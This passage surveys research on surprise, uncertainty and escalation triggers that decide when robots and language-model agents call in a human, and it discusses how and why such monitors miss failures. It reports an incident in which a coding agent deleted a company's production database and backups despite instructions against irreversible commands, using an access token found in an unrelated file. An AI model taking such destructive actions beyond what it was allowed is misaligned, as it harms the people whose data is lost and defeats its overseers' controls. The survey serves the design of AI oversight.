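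A simpler explanation is that the oscillating offsets were much smaller. For the same ε, the growing offset reaches 700 × ε by the end of a full run, while the oscillating one never exceeds ε. Hong compares their effects on HalfCheetah's error at ε = 0.01, where the offsets peak at 7 and 0.01 respectively. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of oscillation from the effect of size.

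The oscillation's size may not fully explain why the detectors missed it. On Ant, the boundary for growing drift corresponds to a final offset between 0.07 and 0.7, so some detectors should probably have reacted to an oscillation that reached 0.5. The Walker2d result is also odd. If its detectors go off in 12% to 44% of nearly undisturbed runs, they should go off by accident in about as many oscillating runs, but they went off in none. Hong may have measured or corrected the two sets of results differently.

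A fairer test would compare an oscillation that peaks at 0.5 with a steady offset of 0.5. Until someone makes that comparison, designers have good reason to test their alarms on oscillating faults, but no good reason to assume these faults are undetectable.

The readings themselves might reveal a problem that the prediction error doesn't. Nasvytis and colleagues built a detector called DEXTER that calculates statistics, such as the number of peaks, over the last 10 readings. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93 on a pole-balancing task with the time-correlated sensor noise that the prediction-error detector PEDM mostly missed. DEXTER would probably need a longer window to detect Hong's oscillation, because 10 steps cover only a tenth of a cycle.

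### Failure before detection

A detector may respond too slowly even if it would eventually flag the problem. When Hopper's readings drifted at ε = 0.05, the robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector had raised an alarm by then.

Slower and much faster drifts were easier to detect. Near the boundary, Hopper sometimes stayed up long enough for the detectors to collect evidence, and at the highest rates they needed only a few steps. At rates in between, Hopper fell within about 30 steps, but Hong estimates that detection needed about 50. That fits the variance detector, which uses a 50-step window, but doesn't explain why the percentile detector also raised no alarm.

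Hopper is an extreme case, since it fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift. But a robot carrying a tall stack of boxes could have the same problem if a small error in its tilt sensor made it tip over.

Hopper takes 125 steps per simulated second, so 25 steps last a fifth of a second, and even a faster detector would not give a person time to help. For failures this quick, the alarm has to trigger an automatic response, such as slowing down or lowering the load. A person can then decide whether the robot should continue.

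### False alarms about possible events

Prediction error can also be high when nothing is wrong. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests whether physically impossible events produce more error than possible ones. It uses V-JEPA2, a video model trained to predict latent states instead of pixels.

In each computer-rendered clip, a ball falls toward a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. Stopping over the gap and falling through the solid platform are physically impossible, while the other two outcomes are possible. Because both motions appear with both platforms, the test separates the effect of the ball's motion from the effect of breaking the laws of physics.

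V-JEPA2 received the first second of each four-second clip, up to just before the ball reached the platform, and predicted the latent states for the rest. The researchers made 256 versions of the scene, varying the ball's size, starting position and color, and the camera position. They chose one error threshold using 24 other versions, then flagged every clip with an error at or above it as impossible.

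| Platform | What the ball does | Physically possible? | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Stops | Yes | 100% |
| Solid | Falls through | No | 54% |
| Gap | Falls through | Yes | 38% |
| Gap | Stops in midair | No | 99% |

Prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped than when it fell, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The threshold flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips, including every one in which the ball landed normally on a solid platform. Balanced accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

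A different threshold would not have helped much, because AUROC across both settings was 0.499. On the solid platform it was 0.083, meaning the possible event usually had the higher error. Over the gap it was 0.882. If the researchers had tested only the gap, they might have concluded that V-JEPA2's error was a good measure of physical impossibility.

The pattern may occur because steady motion is easier to predict than a sudden stop. A warehouse alarm with the same weakness could alert the supervisor when a forklift brakes normally at a crossing, but not when one rolls through without braking.

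Hristov and colleagues found that the error also depended on factors that had little to do with physics. In simulated videos of objects colliding, falling or being pushed by water, they replaced short clips with a single repeated frame. A smaller version of V-JEPA2 usually had a higher error on these still clips than on the originals. Changing the color of a whole clip lowered the error slightly.

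The researchers also tested three world models that take actions into account. Giving these models the wrong action raised their prediction error, so they did use the action. But changing colors also raised the error. In a block-pushing task, a change of hue raised the error of one model, DINO-WM, about 16 times as much as reversing the action did, although the researchers had matched how much each change altered the image.

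The ball test covers one kind of artificial scene and uses V-JEPA2 as released. A robot's own world model, trained on thousands of normal landings, might have much lower prediction error when a ball lands. The results are therefore strongest as a warning against using a general video model as an alarm without testing it on ordinary events where it will be used.

### How a model can encode more than its error reveals

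V-JEPA2 may still encode some physical facts. On another set of videos, Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish possible from impossible events using the model's latent states. It was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method got 49.2% with VideoMAE2, a model trained to fill in missing pixels. The advantage is small, and because the videos were different, it does not show that V-JEPA2 encoded what was wrong with the impossible falls.

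A classifier can find information that is lost in the prediction error, because it learns from labeled examples which parts of the latent state matter, while prediction error averages over all of them. Suppose a latent state contains 1,000 numbers, and only 5 of them reflect whether an object has support. If an impossible event raises the error on each of those 5 by 1, the average error rises by 0.005. If an ordinary stop raises the error on 300 other numbers by 0.05 each, the average rises by 0.015. The ordinary event then raises the average error three times as much, even though a classifier could identify the impossible one from the 5 numbers.

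Designers could train such a classifier for their own robot and use it alongside prediction error, but unlike a surprise alarm, the classifier needs labeled examples of what can go wrong.

### Surprise and the need for review

A better measure of unfamiliarity would still miss some situations that need review. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of an image classifier's mistakes a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch. They simulated one by using the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept the rest, then tested it with two classifiers and 27 sets of OOD images.

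Some of the OOD images showed kinds of objects the classifier had no category for. In most of these tests, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, for example with changed brightness. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

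Real detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the image contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Larger models, more data and estimates of epistemic uncertainty did not solve this. Unlike these methods, prediction error uses what happens next, but that helps only if the outcome contradicts the prediction.

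Even an agent that makes no mistakes may need someone to check what it is about to do. Surprise and the need for review can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Needs review | Doesn't need review |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | A box starts leaking an unknown liquid in the gripper | The robot enters an aisle from the south for the first time |
| **Unsurprising** | An agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records | The robot puts a box on its usual shelf |

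A surprise alarm handles the leaking box and the usual shelf correctly. The unfamiliar view of the aisle causes a false alarm, as the open door did in the fake-goal test. More varied training can reduce these false alarms.

The missed deletion is a harder problem to fix. If the agent deletes records every day, a deletion may get no higher a surprise score than any other step. If its score is at the median for normal steps, a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag half of those steps.

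### Predictable harm

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) gives the account of the company's CEO, Jeremy Crane. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, used for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the real database and its backups. Its instructions forbade irreversible commands that nobody had asked for.

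A surprise alarm might have gone off at the credential mismatch, but mismatches are common in software work, and an agent that called someone about every one would call often. The deletion probably went as the agent predicted, since it sent a command to delete a volume and the volume disappeared. The agent was wrong about what else the volume contained, and it apparently saw nothing that contradicted its belief before the data were gone.

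Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* quotes the agent's later explanation, "I guessed instead of verifying." A language model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, but this one fits the sequence of events. An agent that guesses gets no prediction error until something contradicts the guess.

A harmful request can also be entirely familiar to the agent. Suppose a customer service agent looks up hundreds of addresses a day, and a man stalking a customer pretends to be her and asks for her new address. The agent finds the record, reads out the address and receives a thank-you, all as it predicted. The harm depends on who is asking and why, and the agent may observe neither. An agent that planned to cause harm could also predict the result.

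Domberg and Schildbach expect an agent and its world model to struggle in the same situations because they share training data. That shared data can also lead both to make the same mistake. Suppose a robot has always used a scale that reads 10% too light, and it has to load a shelf that can hold 500 kilograms. It stops when the scale reads 495, but the true weight is 550. The world model predicted a reading of 495, so the surprise score is zero even as the shelf begins to bend. Several models trained on the same readings would all agree, but an independent scale would reveal the mistake.

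### Surprise as one trigger among several

Supporters of surprise triggers can reply that surprise only has to catch some problems that other triggers miss, such as the leaking box, without causing too many false alarms. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* takes a similar view of failure detection in general. It argues that no single control can catch every problem, and recommends controls before an action, during it and across several steps.

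This is a good reply to the objection that surprise is incomplete, but it works only if the other triggers exist. A team that installs a surprise alarm first may assume that all is well whenever the alarm doesn't go off. Guérin and colleagues warn that excellent out-of-distribution detection results can create this false sense of safety.

Prediction error may not flag harm that the agent expects, so the agent also needs rules based on what an action could do, however routine it is. Partnership on AI says that the need for failure detection depends on how serious the consequences could be, whether anyone can undo them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. It lists payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as irreversible. Its high-stakes examples include access to sensitive personal or financial data, changes to critical code, and tasks that affect someone's health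 or safety.

A rule for such actions doesn't always need to involve a person. A company could keep deleted data for 30 days so that the deletion can be undone, or require proof of identity before the agent gives out an address. If a person does approve the action, they need information the agent doesn't have, because a supervisor who looks at the same faulty scale will approve the overloaded shelf too.

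The rules also need to work when the agent misjudges the stakes or ignores its instructions. PocketOS had a rule against irreversible commands, but relied on the agent to follow it. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and argues that an agent's permissions, not its prompts, determine what damage it can do. If the storage service had required a person's approval for every volume deletion, the agent could not have deleted the volume on its own, whatever it believed about the volume.

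## Measuring surprise in language-model agents

A language-model agent, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database, acts through text and screens instead of motors. It runs commands, calls tools and clicks on web pages, and each action returns a file listing, an error message, a new screenshot or some other reply. Designers can still compare predictions with observations, but they must decide what should make the prediction and how to measure the distance between two pieces of text.

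### What could serve as the world model

The simplest candidate for measuring surprise is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Agents normally use these probabilities to write their actions, but the model can also score a tool's reply by calculating how probable each token in it was.

A language model can also write out a full prediction of the next observation. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) prompts models to do this in simulated science experiments and household tasks. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) does the same for web pages, and asks for what will actually happen, even if that is an error message or an unchanged page. Predicting an error can help the agent reconsider before acting. But if the agent acts anyway and the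 predicted error occurs, it causes no surprise.

Most of a web page usually stays the same after a click. If an agent predicts "Order placed" on a page of 1,000 words and "Payment declined" appears instead, 99.8% of the predicted words are still correct. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains its world model to describe only what will change, for the related reason that predicting the whole page teaches the model little. An alarm based on surprise would also benefit from predicting only the changes.

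The world model can be an ordinary program. In *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), a language model writes a Python program that predicts what each available action would do. After every step, the system checks the prediction against the result, and the language model revises the program if the two disagree. In *OPINE-World* (2026), a mismatch stops the current plan and starts a short search for related counterexamples. Both systems use surprise to improve their predictions rather than to decide when to call a person.

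Web agents more often use world models to choose actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes several systems that predict the result of each candidate action and pick the best action. These systems don't need to compare their predictions with what happens afterwards, so good results at choosing actions are not evidence that prediction error would be a good signal for when to call a human.

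### Three signals from one file copy

Suppose an agent has to copy a file to a backup folder and then delete the original, but the disk is full and the copy fails. A monitor could measure how improbable the tool's reply was:

surprise of the reply = −log p(reply | history, action)

This is the negative log-likelihood from earlier, with the reply as the observation. Alternatively, the agent could write down an expectation before acting, such as "the file will appear in the backup folder", then check whether it came true.

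The monitor could also measure the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when every action is equally likely:

action uncertainty = −Σ p(action) × log p(action)

Action uncertainty is different from surprise about the world, because an agent can receive an unexpected error and still be certain what to do next. It can also be uncertain which button to click on a page that looks just as it predicted.

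The table compares the failed copy with a successful one. Suppose the model gives the success message a probability of 98% and the error 2%. The success message includes a random eight-character job number. Each character is one token and has 16 equally likely values. The figures are illustrative and use natural logarithms.

| | Copy succeeds | Copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's reply | Copied. Job 7f3a9c21 | Error: disk full |
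| Surprise of the reply | 22.2 | 3.9 |
| Surprise per token | 1.9 (12 tokens) | 0.8 (5 tokens) |
| Written expectation | Met | Not met |
| Next action | Delete the original (97%) | Try copying again (97%) |
| Action uncertainty | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The successful reply is much more surprising than the error, because nobody could have predicted the job number. The job number contributes 8 × log 16, or about 22.2, and the success message adds only 0.02. This is the noisy TV problem in text form. News causes the same problem. If the tokens in a 500-token article average a surprise of 2, the article scores 1,000 even though nothing is wrong. Dividing by the number of tokens stops long replies from scoring highest just because they are long, but it doesn't make random characters or news easier to predict.

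Designers could replace job numbers and dates with placeholders before scoring a reply, but that would also hide a wrong account number, which a supervisor would want to know about. They could instead set a separate threshold for each tool, so that the alarm compares a news page only with other news pages.

Action uncertainty is the same in both columns because the agent is equally confident about what to do next. It would also be low if the agent misread the error and was 97% confident it should delete the original.

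### How well the surprise of a reply reveals faults

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured the surprise of tool replies directly. They used simulated customer service tasks for a shop and scored each reply twice with the language model Qwen3-8B. The first score used only the tool's schema, which describes its replies, and the second also used the conversation so far:

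gap = surprise per token given schema and conversation − surprise per token given schema only

A random job number is about equally improbable with or without the conversation, so it should mostly cancel out. For correct replies, the gap was negative in all 53 tasks, because the conversation made them easier to predict. A reply that contradicts the conversation should have a gap closer to zero.

The researchers then replaced the reply to one order lookup with an error message, a wrong payment method or a wrong order status. Both wrong values were in the correct format. The table shows how often each change raised the scores above those for the correct reply.

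| Replacement | Surprise given schema only rose | Gap rose |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| Wrong payment method | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

Error messages were easy to detect. The wrong payment method raised the gap in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct one had already appeared in the conversation, but in none of the 6 where it had not. The wrong order status raised the gap only about half the time, no more often than expected by chance. The customer had usually described the order in ordinary words, so detecting the contradiction required understanding the shop's rules, not just comparing text.

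The wrong order status also had the most worrying effect on the agent. Over the rest of the task, it changed the agent's most probable action 15 times, nine times to an action that modifies records and never to one that checks them. An error message changed it 28 times, 16 of them to an action that reads the information again. A monitor that relied on how much replies surprised the agent would therefore catch the error message, which the agent was already likely to check, and often miss the wrong status, which pushed the agent toward changing a customer's order.

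These counts are not detection rates, because Xu and colleagues compared each faulty reply with the correct reply to the same lookup, which a monitor in real use would not have. Such a monitor would need a fixed threshold, and they did not test one or measure false alarms.

An error can also make later replies look suspicious. In all 51 tasks with another tool call, the next reply was correct but had a larger gap when the error was still in the conversation. An alarm that adds up surprise over several steps could therefore count the same failure more than once.

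### Expectations written before acting

A written expectation avoids the problem of random identifiers, because the agent can predict that the copy will succeed without predicting the job number. In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained VeriGUI, an agent that works on phone screens, to write down the change it expects before each action. At the next step, VeriGUI compares the new screen with that expectation and reports either success or no change.

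To create failures for training, the researchers showed the agent an unchanged screen with a history that listed the last action as carried out. During reinforcement learning, the agent earned 1 point for a correct report, lost 2 points for wrongly reporting success, and lost only 0.5 for wrongly reporting a failure. This scoring gave it an incentive to report possible failures.

In tests with the same kind of failure, the two versions of VeriGUI chose a correct recovery action 51.1% and 52.5% of the time. The best open-source competitors did worse. One of them, UI-TARS-7B, repeated failed actions least often but recovered only 45.5% of the time. These figures don't measure detection, so VeriGUI may have detected more failures than it fixed.

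The screen also stayed the same in every failure. Such failures include a button that doesn't respond, but not an agent that deletes the wrong message and sees the screen change much as it expected. To catch that mistake, the agent would have to predict something more specific, such as the sender's name.

*EchoPath* (2026) leaves the comparison to a separate verifier, which looks at screenshots from before and after each action and returns a verdict of succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. The pending verdict can keep an alarm from calling a human too early, when a page doesn't match the expectation because it is still loading.

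The agent still decides which predictions to write down. At PocketOS, the prediction "the volume will be deleted" would have matched the result. Predicting "no production data will be lost" would have produced a mismatch, but too late to prevent the loss.

### Prediction error as an alarm

Few researchers have tested whether the errors of a model that predicts an agent's observations would make a good alarm. The closest test is in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), which uses a monitor that predicts a numerical summary of each step instead of its text. In the basic version, the summary has 43 numbers, covering the words in the step, how probable the agent's own tokens were, which tool the agent called, how long the step took and whether there was an error. The monitor therefore measures surprise about the agent's behavior as well as about the world.

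The monitor is a small neural network trained only on successful runs. It predicts the next summary from the earlier ones, then adds up its errors with CUSUM. Dubey set the alarm threshold from the highest totals in other successful runs, much as in conformal calibration.

Dubey tested the monitor on nine collections of real agent runs with deliberately added faults. It caught between 48% and 100% of runs in which the agent repeated itself. In four of the five collections that included sudden changes of goal, it caught between 66% and 86% of those changes. But it caught at most 20% of cases in which a search returned the wrong document. A wrong but plausible number has no visible effect on the summary, and Dubey concludes that detecting it requires an outside source.

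The threshold also didn't carry over between language models. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model doing the same tasks, AUROC was 0.527 and 75% of the successful runs set off the alarm. Recalibrating on the Llama model's own runs raised AUROC to 0.885. A company that replaces the model behind its agent would therefore have to recalibrate the monitor.

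Simple checks did better than the monitor where Dubey knew what a correct result should look like. A check that recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool replies caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 successful runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the detection rate to 96%. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, but on 120 new runs the two checks still caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Prediction error is more useful for failures that nobody has thought to write a check for.

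In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitoring system that uses surprise only as a starting point, then estimates whether the data, hardware or model could explain it. They define risk separately, as expected harm.

### Uncertainty about the agent's next action

Many studies of when to interrupt a language-model agent measure its uncertainty about its own output rather than its surprise. Uncertainty is easier to measure because the model calculates the probability of each token as it writes, and the measurement is available before the agent acts.

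For commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) estimates surprise by having another model judge each action. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the second model's judgments separated right from wrong actions with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.788 for the agent's own assessment. However, the most probable action is sometimes wrong. When a task calls for an unusual setting, a command with the default settings can look more likely than the correct one. For example, an agent might confidently copy a file to the default folder when the user had asked for a different one.

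Bad actions can also be predicted from the model's internal state. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web agent that, in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, tried to use buttons and search boxes that weren't on the page. A simple classifier predicted these mistakes from the model's internal state with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written any of the action. This signal is about the agent, not about how the website behaved. Blocking this particular mistake doesn't require the classifier, because a program can compare the action with the list of elements on the page, as the researchers did to label their data.

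### Finding the step where help works

Even if uncertainty shows that an agent is likely to fail, someone still has to decide when to step in. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested the timing by rerunning agents with help at different steps. They started with 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on tasks from AppWorld, ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated online store).

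For each run, they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point, inserted one message of help and let the agent finish. They repeated this at every step except the last, with four kinds of help:

- The agent reflected on its progress toward the goal.
- A critic checked the work so far and suggested a correction.
- A stronger model chose the next action.
- An adviser gave guidance based on notes about the agent's past failures.

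This produced about 82,000 continuations. For each one, they calculated

effect of help = final score with help − original score

The effect of help at step 6 is 1 if the agent originally failed and then succeeded with that help, and −1 if it originally succeeded and then failed with it. Ordinary records of an agent's work can't show this effect, because each one covers only a run without help or a run with help at the step someone chose.

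Li and colleagues then calculated 14 measures of uncertainty from the agent's token probabilities at each step. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined them separated failing from successful runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. Both scores are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the classifier would still rate many successful runs as more likely to fail than runs that did fail.

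Uncertainty was much worse at showing where to help. Within each failing run, the researchers ranked the steps by uncertainty and by the effect of help. For guidance based on past failures, the best measure was the model's own estimate of whether its step was correct, but its median rank correlation was only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The same measure was among the worst at identifying failing runs, so designers can't assume that the best measure for detecting failure will also be the best for deciding when to step in.

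One reason is that the step where help works may not be the step with the mistake. In AppWorld runs that help could rescue, a judge usually placed the first mistake in the last third of the run, while help worked best in the middle. For example, an agent might choose the wrong customer at step 12 because it didn't check a list at step 6. Help at step 12 may come too late if the agent has few steps left or has already built on the wrong assumption.

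The best step for getting help also depended on the kind of help. Rankings of the steps in the same run correlated only weakly across the four kinds, between 0.02 and 0.19. None of the four was human help, so the results can't show when to call a person. A team would need to measure that separately, and replaying thousands of runs with a person at every step would be very expensive.

When given at a random step in AppWorld runs that had originally succeeded, all four kinds of help lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale where success counts as 1. A false alarm can therefore turn a success into a failure, as well as waste time.

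### A trigger with a harm budget

Li and colleagues used their measurements to train a trigger called VoS (Value of Steering). It uses all 14 uncertainty measures and the step number to predict how much the final score would change if the agent received help at that step. It triggers help only if the predicted benefit is high enough. The help is always guidance based on past failures, because choosing among the four kinds of help did not improve the results.

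Li and colleagues set the threshold using a harm budget, which limits the share of successful runs that the trigger may disturb. They take the highest predicted benefit in each successful training run and, for a budget of 10%, choose a threshold that at most a tenth of these values reach, much as in conformal calibration. They tried budgets from 5% to 30% and kept the one that gave the best score on the training runs. The limit is approximate because they retrained the predictor after setting the threshold.

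The table shows average scores in percent. "During the run" means that VoS decided at each step using only what had happened so far. "After the run" means that it used the whole run, but no information about whether the run had succeeded, and could go back to an earlier step.

| Tasks | Agent | No help | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
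| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS improved the score in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Almost half of the total gain came from the two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld, and the other ten gained an average of 4.9 points. The gain during the run, which averaged 6.9 points, is more relevant to agents in real use, because an agent can't go back to an earlier step after sending an email or a payment.

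VoS also beat the best of five earlier uncertainty triggers in 11 of the 12 settings, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points. Raising the intervention budget to 100% reduced the gain in nine settings, and helping in every run lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that failing runs tend to be longer, so a detector can look good just by tracking length. Run length probably doesn't explain most of VoS's gain, since two earlier triggers that used only the step number and one kind of uncertainty gained at most 1 point on AppWorld.

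The harm budget covers only the harm of disturbing a task that would have succeeded. A run that completes its task by revealing someone's private data could count as a success, and VoS would learn not to intervene. VoS also needs the model's token probabilities and a new set of replayed runs for each agent, type of task and kind of help. Asking the agent for its confidence is a poor substitute, because Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps.

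### Escalating to a stronger model

Some systems hand over the whole task instead of giving advice. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) and *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) both call this escalation, but the task goes to a stronger model, not a person.

In Shaikh's method, a small model keeps an estimate of the probability that its answer will be correct. It updates the estimate with evidence from each new token, such as how uncertain it was when it wrote the token. If a given level of uncertainty is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the estimated odds of a correct answer are divided by three. An estimate of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) would drop to about 33% (odds of 0.5 to 1).

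When the small model has finished its answer, it should escalate if

B < q − γ / L

where q is the chance that the stronger model is right, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of a wrong answer. If q is 90%, γ is 0.15 and L is 1, the small model should escalate when its estimated chance of success is below 75%. Earlier on, it may be better to wait, because the next few tokens could settle the matter cheaply. In Shaikh's simulation, the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last token, then jumped to 75%.

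The method depends on the estimate being accurate. Shaikh simulated wrong answers that produced the same signals as right ones. When these made up 30% of the wrong answers, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Because these mistakes looked like correct answers, the model also escalated less often, 37% of the time instead of 47%.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version on 257 programming tasks, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a stronger one with 7 billion. This version used a constant threshold instead of the more elaborate rule about when to wait. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. Escalating 37% of the tasks to the larger model raised the success rate to 74.7%, with about as many tokens in total as the small model used alone. The token count understates the compute the method used, since each token from the larger model takes more compute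 to produce.

The estimate separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.758 by the end, but was close to guessing at the start. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong, so escalating to it could not have fixed those. The tasks involved no tools and the signals came entirely from the model's own writing, so they tested action uncertainty, not surprise.

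LEASH compares the internal state of a weaker agent with its states in past runs. It measures the distance to the average state in successful runs and in failed runs, and calculates

score = (distance to successes)² − (distance to failures)²

A higher score means the current state looks more like past failures. LEASH checks the score before the task begins and after each action, and hands the rest of the task to Claude Opus 5 if the score crosses a threshold.

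Wang and colleagues tested LEASH on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a computer desktop. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weaker agent, LEASH completed 73.7% of the tasks and escalated 64.1% of them. The weaker agent completed 37.4% alone, and Claude Opus 5 completed 72.9%. Escalating about the same share of tasks at random gave a completion rate of 61.7%, so choosing which tasks to escalate helped.

Part of that advantage came from having the weaker agent keep monitoring after escalation. If the weaker agent's own score rises, Claude Opus 5 has to reconsider its next action. Without this monitoring, the success rate was 67.9%, about 6 points above random escalation instead of 12.

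The score predicted failure during a task only slightly better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58 for the two agents tested. LEASH could still do well because the stronger model was so much better that even a poorly chosen escalation often helped. That advantage may not carry over to a human supervisor, who can't take over 64% of an agent's tasks.

LEASH's score also doesn't measure novelty. A state that is far from both successes and failures can have the same score as one that is close to both, because the two distances cancel out. The agent might therefore not call a human when it encounters a desktop program it has never seen, even though Wang and colleagues based the score on methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

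## Deciding whether an alarm should reach a person

Calling a person about an alarm takes up their time. It can also spoil a run that was going well, as Li and colleagues found with automated help. An alarm should therefore reach a person only if the likely benefit of the call outweighs the time and the risk.

### Weighing the costs of a call

By this reasoning, the agent should escalate if

chance of failure × chance of repair × loss avoided > cost of review + chance of success × harm of interruption

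The chance of failure is the probability that the run will fail without help, and the chance of success is one minus that. The chance of repair is the probability that the person will prevent a failure that would otherwise happen.

Suppose a failed warehouse order costs $200, the supervisor can prevent half of these failures, and each review costs $5 of the supervisor's time. Interrupting a run that would have succeeded causes $10 of harm on average, through delays and mistaken corrections.

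| Chance of failure | Expected gain from calling | Expected cost of calling | Call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 × 0.5 × $200 = $30 | $5 + 0.70 × $10 = $12 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5 | $5 + 0.95 × $10 = $14.50 | No |

With these figures, a call is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds about 14%. If a failure cost $20,000 instead, the agent should call once the chance exceeds 0.15%. If the loss stayed at $200 but the supervisor could prevent just one failure in ten, the agent should call only when the chance of failure exceeds 50%.

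The surprise score affects only one of these quantities, the chance of failure. The same score can therefore justify a call on one task but not on another, so a single alarm threshold will be wrong for some tasks.

Designers also have to convert the score into a probability of failure. If 30 of the last 100 alarms of some kind came before a failure, 30% is a reasonable estimate for the next one. But if a supervisor answered all of those alarms, the team can't tell from the records which runs would have failed without help. It can find out by leaving some alarms unanswered on tasks where a failure would do little harm.

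### Errors that agents repair themselves

An agent may notice and correct its own error. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues measured how often this happens, using ReInBench, a dataset they built from 1,259 recorded runs by language-model agents. Two language models marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help.

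| Model | Tasks | Errors | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop (OSWorld) | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop (OSWorld) | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop (OSWorld) | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web (Online-Mind2Web) | 201 | 32.8% |

The web figure is not directly comparable with the others because the tasks and agent software were different. The web records also had no screenshots, which may have made some repairs harder to confirm.

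The three desktop models also differed when compared only on tasks where all of them had made errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Of the tasks where at least one model repaired all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8%. A company that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore measure self-repair again.

The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake two steps after the wrong click and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

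An agent can repair all its errors and still fail its task. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every error the researchers had marked, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. The first rate may be higher partly because easier tasks have errors that are easier to repair.

After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair, but some types of error may also be easier to repair. Either way, a monitor could reasonably wait longer before calling someone about a type of error that the agent has already repaired once.

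### When to wait and when to stop

Waiting can save unnecessary calls. Suppose an agent has just made an error on a desktop task and has a 55% chance of repairing it, about the average in ReInBench. For simplicity, assume that the task fails if the agent doesn't repair the error and succeeds if it does. With the earlier costs, the expected net gain from calling immediately is

0.45 × 0.5 × $200 − $5 − 0.55 × $10 = $34.50

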